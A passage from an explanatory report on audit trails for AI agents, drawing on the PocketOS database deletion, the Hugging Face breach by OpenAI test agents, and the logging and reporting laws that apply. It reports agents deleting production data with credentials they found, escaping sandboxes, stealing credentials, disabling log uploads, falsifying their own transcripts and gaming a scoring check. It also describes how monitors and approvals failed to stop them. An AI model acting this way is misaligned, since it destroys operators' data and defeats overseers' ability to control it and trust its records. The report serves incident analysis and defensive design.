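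The proposal is an individual internet draft, not a standard. Anyone can submit such a draft to the IETF for discussion. The April version was set to expire on 15 October 2026. In July, the IETF's page for Emirdag's draft still listed only that version and named no IETF group responsible for it. Competing proposals include *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which also uses a hash chain but makes signatures optional.

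Emirdag's company, VERIDIC, has a commercial interest in the idea. *Evidence Envelope Specification* (Emirdag, 2026) lets anyone use the record format but keeps VERIDIC's system for storing the records proprietary.

### Privacy, volume and motive

*Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) warns that coding agents handle private source code, credentials and unreleased features, so a company cannot safely assume it may send every prompt to a central log.

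Halo-record stores a redacted summary and hashes of the arguments. Its documentation overstates the protection when it says this keeps secrets and personal data out "by construction". Zorz explains that the redaction matches common patterns, so it could miss a password in an unusual format or a sentence about a customer's illness. A plain hash may not hide a short value either, because someone could hash every possible phone number until one matched.

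*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a way to meet a customer's request to delete their data while keeping a log that nobody can quietly change. The company encrypts the sensitive contents and leaves the encrypted text out of the hash calculation, so it can erase that text later and the chain still verifies. The log then shows that an action took place, but without its full details. Emirdag notes that even without any contents, the times and numbers of the records reveal how busy an agent was.

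The chain itself adds little overhead. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured about 48 microseconds of processing and 512 bytes of storage per event, mostly on simulated work. At that rate, 17,600 events would add less than a second of processing and about 9 megabytes of storage.

Keeping everything the model reads takes far more space. One example model call in Microsoft Azure's documentation has 29,828 tokens of input. If 17,600 calls each had that much input, at about four characters per token, the text would fill roughly 2 gigabytes. A recorder could avoid using much of that space by storing repeated text only once.

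Reading the log takes longer than writing it. Zorz calculates that one person reading one action a minute would need twelve days without a break to read 17,600 actions. A log divided into separate fields is easier to search than plain text. Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain-text log for a particular safety check and got 79 matches, only one of which was correct. Searching by field returned just the correct entry. They had planted the incident and written the queries themselves, so the results of a real investigation would probably be less clear-cut.

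It is harder to find out why an agent acted than what it did. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their log because it raises privacy concerns and some model providers may prohibit customers from storing it. Emirdag allows a hash of the reasoning, which can prove that a saved copy is unchanged but is useless if nobody saved one. Without the reasoning, a log can fail to show an agent's motives. Hugging Face, for example, could not tell from the actions it recovered that many of the agents were worried about an imagined checker.

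A sealed record does not prove that the agent's reasoning was honest, as Miracle Owolabi, who writes as arksher and is developing a similar tool, points out in *Can You Prove Your Log Wasn't Edited?* One way to test a stated reason is to rerun the agent from the same inputs with one detail changed, such as the error message it said it was responding to, and see whether it still chooses the deletion. A single rerun would prove little, since a model can respond differently to identical inputs, but a clear difference over many reruns would be good evidence that the detail affected its choice. To run this test, the company has to keep the agent's full inputs, including any customer data and credentials in them.

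## Would an audit trail have prevented the damage?

PocketOS would still have lost its data even with a complete, unalterable record of the deletion. A company that runs agents can try to prevent a harmful action, stop it partway, recover from it, or establish afterwards what happened. An audit trail does the last of these. It can also help stop an action if a person or program reads it in time and can cut the agent off. Some products sold as audit trails also prevent harm by blocking actions, which is a separate function from recording them.

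### What the records showed at PocketOS

While the data was still missing, Crane could already say which agent had sent the deletion request, which token it had used and how long the deletion took, all without a special audit-trail product.

The agent's reason for choosing deletion is less certain. An audit trail at PocketOS could have kept any text the model wrote just before the deletion request, which would be better evidence than the model's confession. PocketOS's records could not have settled the disagreement over whether Railway stored the backups in the deleted volume or only made them look unavailable. That would take Railway's storage records.

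An audit trail would not have saved the database. An inventory of credentials and what each one could do might have, because it would have shown that a token on disk could delete production storage. But PocketOS would have had to make that inventory beforehand, and it could have done so only if it had known what Railway's token allowed.

### What the records showed at Hugging Face

Hugging Face reconstructed the attack largely from ordinary logs and some the agents had left behind. According to the summary quoted by Schneier, Hugging Face staff retrieved the agents' logs from the hijacked sandbox while shutting the attackers out, then matched them to the platform's logs. noze reports that network records ruled out bulk copying from the internal database the agents had read.

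Much of the evidence was hard to read. The agents had compressed and scrambled their traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter as many stolen secrets as Hugging Face found after reproducing the scrambling key. SANS, a security training organisation, adds that the agents' monologues and benchmark code resembling rootkits (software that hides an intruder) cluttered the 17,000 or so events. It recommends rebuilding machines from copies known to be clean rather than trying to reconstruct an attack path that may be partly imaginary.

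Hugging Face did not know who was attacking it. OpenAI had transcripts that would have shown who it was, but had not connected them with the break-in. Another copy of the transcripts would not have helped unless somebody had read it.

The records themselves also had gaps. Wijk and colleagues still do not know why so many agents stopped at once on 12 July. A log of what ended each run, and on whose instruction, would show why. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated the times instead and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Wijk and colleagues explain that most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because its working environment had been reset. A recorder that timestamped each entry and immediately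 sent it to another machine would have avoided both problems.

The investigators also cannot rule out that agents altered the message board, though they think it unlikely because every attempt they saw failed. OpenAI saved its copy of the board on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator permissions on machines that ran Artifactory. If an outsider had held a hash of the board from 18 July, anyone could now check whether the messages posted by then had changed.

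### How much time a reviewer has

People had very different amounts of time to react in the two incidents. The longer intervals below come from OpenAI's and noze's timelines.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The PocketOS agent sends its request | Database and backups are gone | 9 seconds |
| A Hugging Face server first reveals private files | Agents run their own commands there | 11½ hours |
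| A Hugging Face server first reveals private files | Agents have administrator access to several clusters | 18 hours |
| Agents post their first message after OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory | A Hugging Face server reveals private files | 2½ days |
| OpenAI's monitoring tool raises the June alert | A Hugging Face server reveals private files | 2 weeks |

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour. That would have been early enough at any point in the Hugging Face attack, but the PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds. When a deletion happens that fast, only a check before the command runs can help.

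Even days of warning would not give people enough time to read everything. Zorz calculated that reading the 17,600 recovered actions at one a minute would take 12 days without a break, which is equivalent to 37 eight-hour working days. On 11 July the agents took 7,677 actions, or 5.3 a minute. Reading them at that pace as they happened would have required six people at all hours, or 18 people on eight-hour shifts.

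Software can reduce the amount a person has to read. Hugging Face grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters. At one a minute, one person could read them all in 4.4 days without sleep, almost exactly as long as the attack lasted. But Hugging Face only did the grouping after the attack.

Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune, so a reviewer would have spent most of the time reading failed attempts. Ignoring failures would not be safe either. SANS notes that the early probes at Hugging Face were individually too weak to trigger an escalation but mattered together. Hugging Face also lists "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret" among the things that AI attackers sharply increase, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026).

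OpenAI's transcripts are far longer. If each of the 1,300 held a million tokens, which is probably too low, and a token is three quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours to read them all. That is more than 30 years of full-time work, and the outside investigators had six days on site.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, and it made mistakes that they did not notice for some time. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only parts of it. Wijk and colleagues think that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation by hand in the time they had. A company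 that automates its log review should also expect more errors in return for a faster review, and will need people to check a sample of what the software marks as harmless.

### Stopping an agent partway

Hugging Face's experience shows that recording signs of an attack doesn't guarantee a prompt response. According to noze, several of the company's security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody connected them or raised their priority. The security company Sophos stresses that the attack was "loud" and that existing detections caught it. Both accounts can be true, since the detections worked but the last recovered attacker action came more than 39 hours after the agents had gained administrator access to several clusters.

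Most of that interval fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

OpenAI had a different problem in June, when its on-call staff traced the alert correctly but let the run continue. A better log would probably have given them the same facts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as missing some warnings and failing to act on others, and the June alert was among those it didn't act on.

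Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false are expected to pause the activity. On 19 July, responders began stopping the runs more than five and a half hours after the alert. If the new rule had been in force and the alert had reached them at once, they would have paused the runs about five hours sooner. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers. The drawback is that a false alarm at night can interrupt legitimate work, including runs that have been going for days.

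The monitoring in this plan depends on a record of the agents' reasoning and tool calls, because OpenAI's monitors read both. OpenAI already had such monitoring before July, but used it mainly on its internal coding agents, not on research tests. It estimates that the current system would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made the estimate with hindsight, and an alert would have helped only if staff had responded differently than they did in June.

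Many companies may be unable to stop an agent even after deciding to. IDC reports that 35% of security leaders cannot shut down a rogue agent once it is in use, and that 60% lack basic controls for containing one. These figures come from a page that promotes IDC's research service and gives no details of the survey, so they are only a rough guide. If they are roughly right, a large minority of customers could have a good audit trail and still be unable to stop an accident they can see happening.

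### Safeguards that act earlier

The security company Kaspersky also sells protection against attacks, but in *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* it usefully asks which missing controls allowed the attack to succeed. Excessive access is much of the answer for both the wipes and the break-in.

Two episodes in the Hugging Face attack come close to a natural experiment on limiting credentials. In one, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol obtained the temporary credentials of a production machine. According to OpenAI, they let it read information about that machine and the program running there, but the system refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Elsewhere in the attack, agents stole a credential for a shared connector. The connector's account had the highest level of privilege because of a setup error, so this one credential gave them administrator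 access to several clusters, according to noze. The agents were just as persistent in both cases, but the connector credential allowed more access.

Limiting an agent's credentials requires someone to predict what it will need. The job stops whenever the prediction is wrong, which tempts a busy developer to grant everything. The service also has to offer narrow credentials, and the limit must apply to every credential the agent can reach. The PocketOS agent's first credential did not work, and it did the damage with another one it found.

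This safeguard is also not enough on its own. When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, it removed a shared credential from new test runs, but two days later agents reached the internet through a different flaw. OpenAI concludes that companies need several independent controls, so that one unknown flaw does not give access to everything.

Separating test and production systems would have protected Lemkin's contact records, because Replit's agent could then have wiped only a test database. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the agent left it by using a credential that worked in production. OpenAI's sandboxes had a similar weakness in Artifactory, which they all shared. Two systems are separate only if no credential or service lets an agent cross from one to the other.

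A second environment costs money, and keeping it similar enough to the real one for useful tests takes effort. Grigorev had combined two projects to save 5 to 10 dollars a month. The burden was much greater for OpenAI. It at first cut off outgoing network access for its research sandboxes, and it removed Artifactory from them altogether. The company also scaled back its research for a time, according to SiliconANGLE's *New details on OpenAI/Hugging Face attack emerge* (2026).

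Crane asked for human approval of deletions, which would have stopped the PocketOS deletion if the person reviewing the request had understood it. Grigorev's approval of `terraform destroy` shows why the reviewer's understanding matters.

Approvals also become less useful when agents ask for them too often. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent asks for permission 100 times a day and one request in 5,000 would destroy something important. The developer would see a dangerous request about once every 50 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones, and may well have stopped reading them. If only two of the 100 daily requests are deletions, the company could require approval only for those. One in 100 of the remaining requests would then be dangerous, which gives the developer a much better reason to read them.

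The details in an approval request also matter. Terraform can list everything a command would remove, and a person is more likely to object to a list containing the production database than to the words "clean up duplicates". Some cloud services can also simulate an action, and Carreira told Fortune that the agents at Hugging Face used that option for every destructive cloud request they made. A company could require its own agents to run such simulations first and show the approver the results. The drawback of requiring approval is that an agent left to work overnight may spend the night waiting for an answer.

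A second model can handle some of the requests instead. In OpenAI's coding product, the reviewing model can block a risky tool call or ask the user. OpenAI tested this reviewer on runs from the Hugging Face incident, with encouraging results. But those runs were full of hacking, so the test does not show how often the reviewer would interrupt harmless work, or whether it would catch one plausible-looking deletion in an ordinary coding job.

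Railway's 48-hour delay on deleting volumes would have saved PocketOS's data, and Crane raised the alarm so quickly that even a one-hour delay would have been enough. However, the customer or the host pays to store unwanted data for two more days, and a script that relies on immediate deletion may fail. The delay also applies only to deleting volumes, so it would not protect against a command that empties a table inside the database and leaves the volume in place.

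**Backups that the agent could not reach** rescued both Grigorev and Crane, although neither had arranged them. With such backups, a company can lose only what it has added or changed since the last copy. PocketOS's own independent backup was three months old, while a nightly one would have limited the loss to a day's data. Backups take up storage, and somebody has to test that they can be restored. They also give an intruder another copy of customer data to steal.

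Delays and backups would have done little for Hugging Face, because the agents there copied data and left the originals in place, and a backup cannot make stolen data secret again. To protect against theft, a company has to limit access or notice the thief early, and SANS recommends decoys for early detection. A decoy might be a fake credential that no employee has any reason to use, so any attempt to use it is a strong sign of trouble. Agents that try whatever keys they find seem especially likely to use one. At PocketOS, though, a decoy might have raised the alarm only seconds before the agent tried the real token.

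### What a record is good for

Audit trails are still worth keeping, because prevention will sometimes fail and a company then has to decide what to change. If an employee approved a misleading request, the company needs to rewrite it, and if the agent used a forgotten token, the company needs to find the others. Shared credentials make it harder to work out what happened. Many of OpenAI's test runs used the same Artifactory credential, so the credential alone could not show which agent had made a request. Logging each agent's requests under a separate identity would have shown this.

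Records can also prevent later accidents by revealing near misses. An agent may search unrelated files for tokens many times before it uses one to delete anything, and a company that spots these searches in its logs can remove the tokens first. OpenAI's June incident was a near miss of this kind on a much larger scale. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst cases, ideally with independent researchers. The benefit depends on those investigations, and OpenAI had plenty of material to learn from in June.

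After a claim, insurers need a record that shows whether an agent, an employee or an intruder caused the loss, and whether the customer had used the safeguards it promised. A log that the customer could have edited is weak evidence on either point. Brian Kuan, halo-record's developer, told Zorz that insurers are starting to ask for tamper-evident logs, and that vendors adopt them because "it closes deals". He hopes to earn money from such logs, so his account is a sign of interest more than proof of demand.

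The evidence more clearly supports keeping records outside the agent's control. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified entries in their own transcripts. Willison quotes a command from the Hugging Face attack that started a networking program and turned off log uploads to the program's maker. The agent may have wanted to hide, or it may have copied a common setting. The program's output went to a temporary file on a machine the agents controlled, where they could have altered or deleted it.

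Investigators also have reason to want a copy kept outside the operator's control. OpenAI chose which transcripts to provide and assured the investigators that it had removed nothing from them. Wijk and colleagues noticed no sign of removals and praise the company's openness, but they had to take part of this on trust, and the next company in such an accident may be less forthcoming. If an independent custodian held a copy, or even just regular hashes and a count of the entries, it would be much harder for a company to leave out an embarrassing part.

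Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* concludes that companies have too little insight into what agents do. That is true of Hugging Face, which could see the attackers' commands but not their discussions. It is less true of OpenAI, which had stored both but assigned nobody to read them.

### Whose agents the product would have recorded

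An audit-trail product covers the agents its customer runs. If Hugging Face had installed one, it would have recorded Hugging Face's own agents, but the attackers worked from OpenAI's sandboxes and a hijacked application on Modal. Hugging Face could observe the attackers only once their requests reached its systems, where server and network logs already recorded them.

OpenAI was the company that could have used such a product on the attackers. The product might have given OpenAI exact times, more complete transcripts and perhaps an earlier alert. Hugging Face would have had no say in whether OpenAI bought it, turned it on for that test or acted on what it showed.

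PocketOS ran the agent that deleted its data, so a recorder on its systems could have captured the whole sequence. To prevent the deletion, the product would also have needed to hold the request before it left the machine. A tool that checked only the agent's approved connections could have missed the request, because the agent sent it straight to Railway with the token it had found.

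## Do laws and standards require such records?

A company that runs an ordinary coding agent, as PocketOS did, usually has no specific legal duty to keep an audit trail of the agent's actions. The logging rules in the European Union's AI Act, which vendors often cite, cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk and do not apply until December 2027. Securities brokers in the United States must keep certain business records, whether a person or an agent produces them. A few large AI developers must also report serious incidents, a separate duty from keeping logs.

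### The EU AI Act's logging rules

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work. Three of its articles deal with logs.

Article 12 requires providers to design high-risk systems to allow for "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system", according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must capture events that help identify when the system may have become a risk or undergone a substantial change, and events that the provider and deployer need to monitor it.

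Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Providers of other systems must work out which events matter. The article does not mention tool calls or the text a person saw before approving an action, and it does not require a hash chain or other protection against editing.

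Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*), and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both must keep the logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless another law sets a different period. The duty covers only logs under their control, so a customer whose vendor holds all the logs may have little to keep.

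Six months can be too short a time to keep records for investigating what agents did. When Cable and colleagues published their study of urlquery.net in late September 2026, the requests from 6 March were more than six months old.

The paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people work with a high-risk system. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over who was responsible for what, or to oversight that nobody properly exercised. The invented case of Reyes, who approved a "repair" that deleted a table, is a failure of this kind. But the paper's reading is stricter than the wording of Article 12, which does not specify how much of the exchange between person and system a log must contain.

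### Which agents count as high-risk

A system can become high-risk in two ways. One depends on EU product law, according to *High-risk AI systems*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. It applies when the AI system is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

The other depends on what the system is for. *Annex III* of the Act lists uses in eight areas:

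- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and emergency calls
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and elections

Software development is not on the list, so an ordinary coding agent is not high-risk, even if it holds an administrator's credential for a production database.

The classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, as the law firm Gowling WLG stresses in its account of the Commission's draft guidelines. It does not depend on how much damage an agent could do. The agent at DataTalks.Club deleted students' homework and projects, but its job was to move a website. A system that a training institution used to grade the same homework could be high-risk, because evaluating learning outcomes is on the list of high-risk uses. An agent sold for filtering job applications could also be high-risk,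 even if it ran on the same model as a coding agent.

Critical infrastructure is the closest category for companies that host other people's data. The draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* include an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, because the system directly protects people and the building. They exclude systems that manage trouble tickets, predict network load or adapt a network to customers' needs. An agent that maintains a hosting company's databases looks more like the excluded examples, although one mistake could destroy the data of many businesses.

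### When the duties begin

The logging duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III. On 24 July 2026, the EU published an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by product law. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The EU said it postponed the duties because technical standards and national supervision arrangements were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 12, as the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* shows.

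A vendor post from spring 2026 that gave August 2026 as the deadline was correct when it was written. It is now wrong to say that the duties are already in force, but the mistake is easy to make because most of the Act's other rules did start in August 2026. Obsign, which sells a system for controlling and recording agents, lists Article 12 under the heading "Why it matters now", although no customer has to comply with it for more than a year.

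Some high-risk systems may never have to comply, because the logging rules will apply to a system already on the market when they take effect only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For example, if a company starts selling a program for screening job applicants in November 2027 and doesn't change its design, the program could stay exempt indefinitely. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

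### Rule 17a-4 and American brokers

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves, to keep records such as customers' orders and business communications, mostly for three or six years. The rule used to require firms to store electronic records in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase.

A 2022 amendment allows a firm to instead use a system that permits changes, provided the system keeps a complete audit trail. The trail must show every modification and deletion, when each happened and, where applicable, who made it. It must also hold enough information to recreate the original record.

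Obsign presents the amendment as an endorsement of its design, a "tamper-evident audit trail". The design only partly matches the amendment, because Obsign advertises that it stores hashes of sensitive inputs and never the inputs themselves, and nobody can recreate an original record from its hash. A broker that had to preserve one of those inputs would need to keep it somewhere else.

Under the rule, a brokerage must keep the record of a customer's order whether an AI agent or an employee placed it. But the rule doesn't require the firm to keep every tool call made by an agent repairing the firm's login page, and it doesn't apply to companies outside the securities business, such as PocketOS.

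Obsign cites more than $390 million that the SEC collected in 2024 from firms that had not preserved their records. Those cases concerned employees who discussed business in text messages and other unapproved channels. They show that the SEC enforces its record-keeping rules, but not that it has penalised anyone over an agent's logs. Obsign adds that FINRA, the industry body that supervises brokers, asks firms in its 2026 priorities to keep audit trails and have people check AI actions before they take effect. The priorities describe what FINRA's examiners will look at and do not create new rules, but examiners are likely to question a broker that ignores them.

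### AIUC-1 and insurers

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which combines certification with insurance. No law requires companies to adopt it, but a vendor may seek certification to reassure customers, or a customer may require it in a contract.

Halo-record's developer, Brian Kuan, told Zorz that AIUC-1 now requires tamper-evident logging while an agent runs. If so, it requires more than Article 12 does, though Kuan has an interest in the claim. He also complained that agent vendors have poor options when a customer reviews their security: a certification designed for conventional software, an expensive new audit standard, or their own logs, which the customer has to take on trust.

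A customer who relies on a certificate would still need to know which actions the log covers and whether anyone outside the vendor holds the log's hashes.

Insurers could make such a standard more binding by requiring such logs as a condition of cover, which would go further than the questions Kuan describes. An insurer could then refuse to pay for a wiped database because the customer had no acceptable record of the deletion.

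### Reporting an incident

Laws on incident reporting do not automatically require an audit trail, since a company can report an accident even if it kept hardly any logs. However, a developer with poor records may struggle to discover that it has something to report, and even perfect logs do not ensure that a company will disclose an accident.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to companies that develop the most powerful models, not to every business that uses one. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and requires reports within 15 days. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), so it was not in force when Hugging Face was attacked.

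SB 53 requires a report of a "critical safety incident", which it defines in four ways. Two require death or bodily injury, caused either by unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or by the developer losing control of the model. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack fits none of these three, because it injured no one and caused no known loss on that scale.

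The remaining definition might fit. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, except in evaluations designed to bring out such deception. Some of OpenAI's agents had falsified entries in their transcripts, and the exception may not apply because ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking, not deception. But the agents were mostly trying to fool a scoring check that did not exist, and OpenAI could argue that this showed no increase in catastrophic risk. The 15 days run from discovery, and OpenAI learned of its part in the attack on 20 July, so it would have had until 4 August to report.

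Since August 2025, the AI Act has also required providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, although enforcement began only in August 2026, after the attack. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The theft of credentials and source code does not obviously meet any of these criteria. The strongest argument for reporting the attack is probably that the agents accessed private data, if that access infringed users' rights.

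For a wiped database, ordinary data protection law is more likely to matter than any AI law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, accidentally destroying personal data can count as a breach even if nobody steals it. The company responsible for the data has 72 hours after learning of the breach to notify the regulator, unless the loss is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. It must also document every breach, its effects and the company's response. A car rental firm in the EU that lost its customers' bookings the way PocketOS's clients did would have to consider these duties, whether an AI agent or an engineer had sent the command.

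### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that it was responsible for the attack. At the end of November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise he would have to introduce it again, though by then he will be one of the leaders of a Democratic majority.

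The bill would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful AI systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so after a serious incident. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. PocketOS would be far below that threshold.

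Lieu's office wrote in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill would "preserve forensic records". But the bill itself, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require a company to preserve a model's weights and its telemetry, the data a system produces about its own operation, only after the department orders it to. It would not require the company to record its agents' actions beforehand, so an order could not preserve tool calls that were never logged or logs that had already been deleted.

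The bill separately requires a report within 15 days of a "covered incident". Lieu's office cited the Hugging Face attack as a problem the bill addresses, but the definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in a test. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, which may explain the mismatch. The attack is arguably still covered, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But OpenAI could have disputed a duty to report, because the bill does not define "other structured testing" and because the company had never released the model behind most of the attacking agents.

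A database wipe could come closer to the definition of a covered incident. One kind of covered incident requires ten deaths or $100 million in damage, which rules out all three wipes. Another is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This kind has no minimum damage, and the examples include disobeying instructions in a "high-stakes context". Lemkin's agent ran a command during a code freeze. If the department regarded a live business database as high-stakes, and the agent's model came from a covered company, that company might have to report the wipe.

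IDC cites the bill in urging companies to prepare shutdown controls and audit trails, but wrongly describes the government's power as resting on an "undefined catastrophic-risk standard". The department must first determine that a covered incident has occurred, and the bill defines covered incidents, though parts of the definition are vague. IDC also warns that the penalties, up to $20 million a day for defying an order, would weigh more heavily on smaller vendors. The revenue threshold would exempt most small vendors, although the department could revise the definitions every year.

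Other bills in Congress concern shutdowns or reporting. In September, Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce his own kill switch bill, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that no vote was scheduled. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce, who would decide which models the act covers, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*.

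As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas that include incident reporting and outside audits. In November, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would instead keep state laws that offer more protection than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast reported at the end of the month that the sponsors had not yet released bill text matching the outline.
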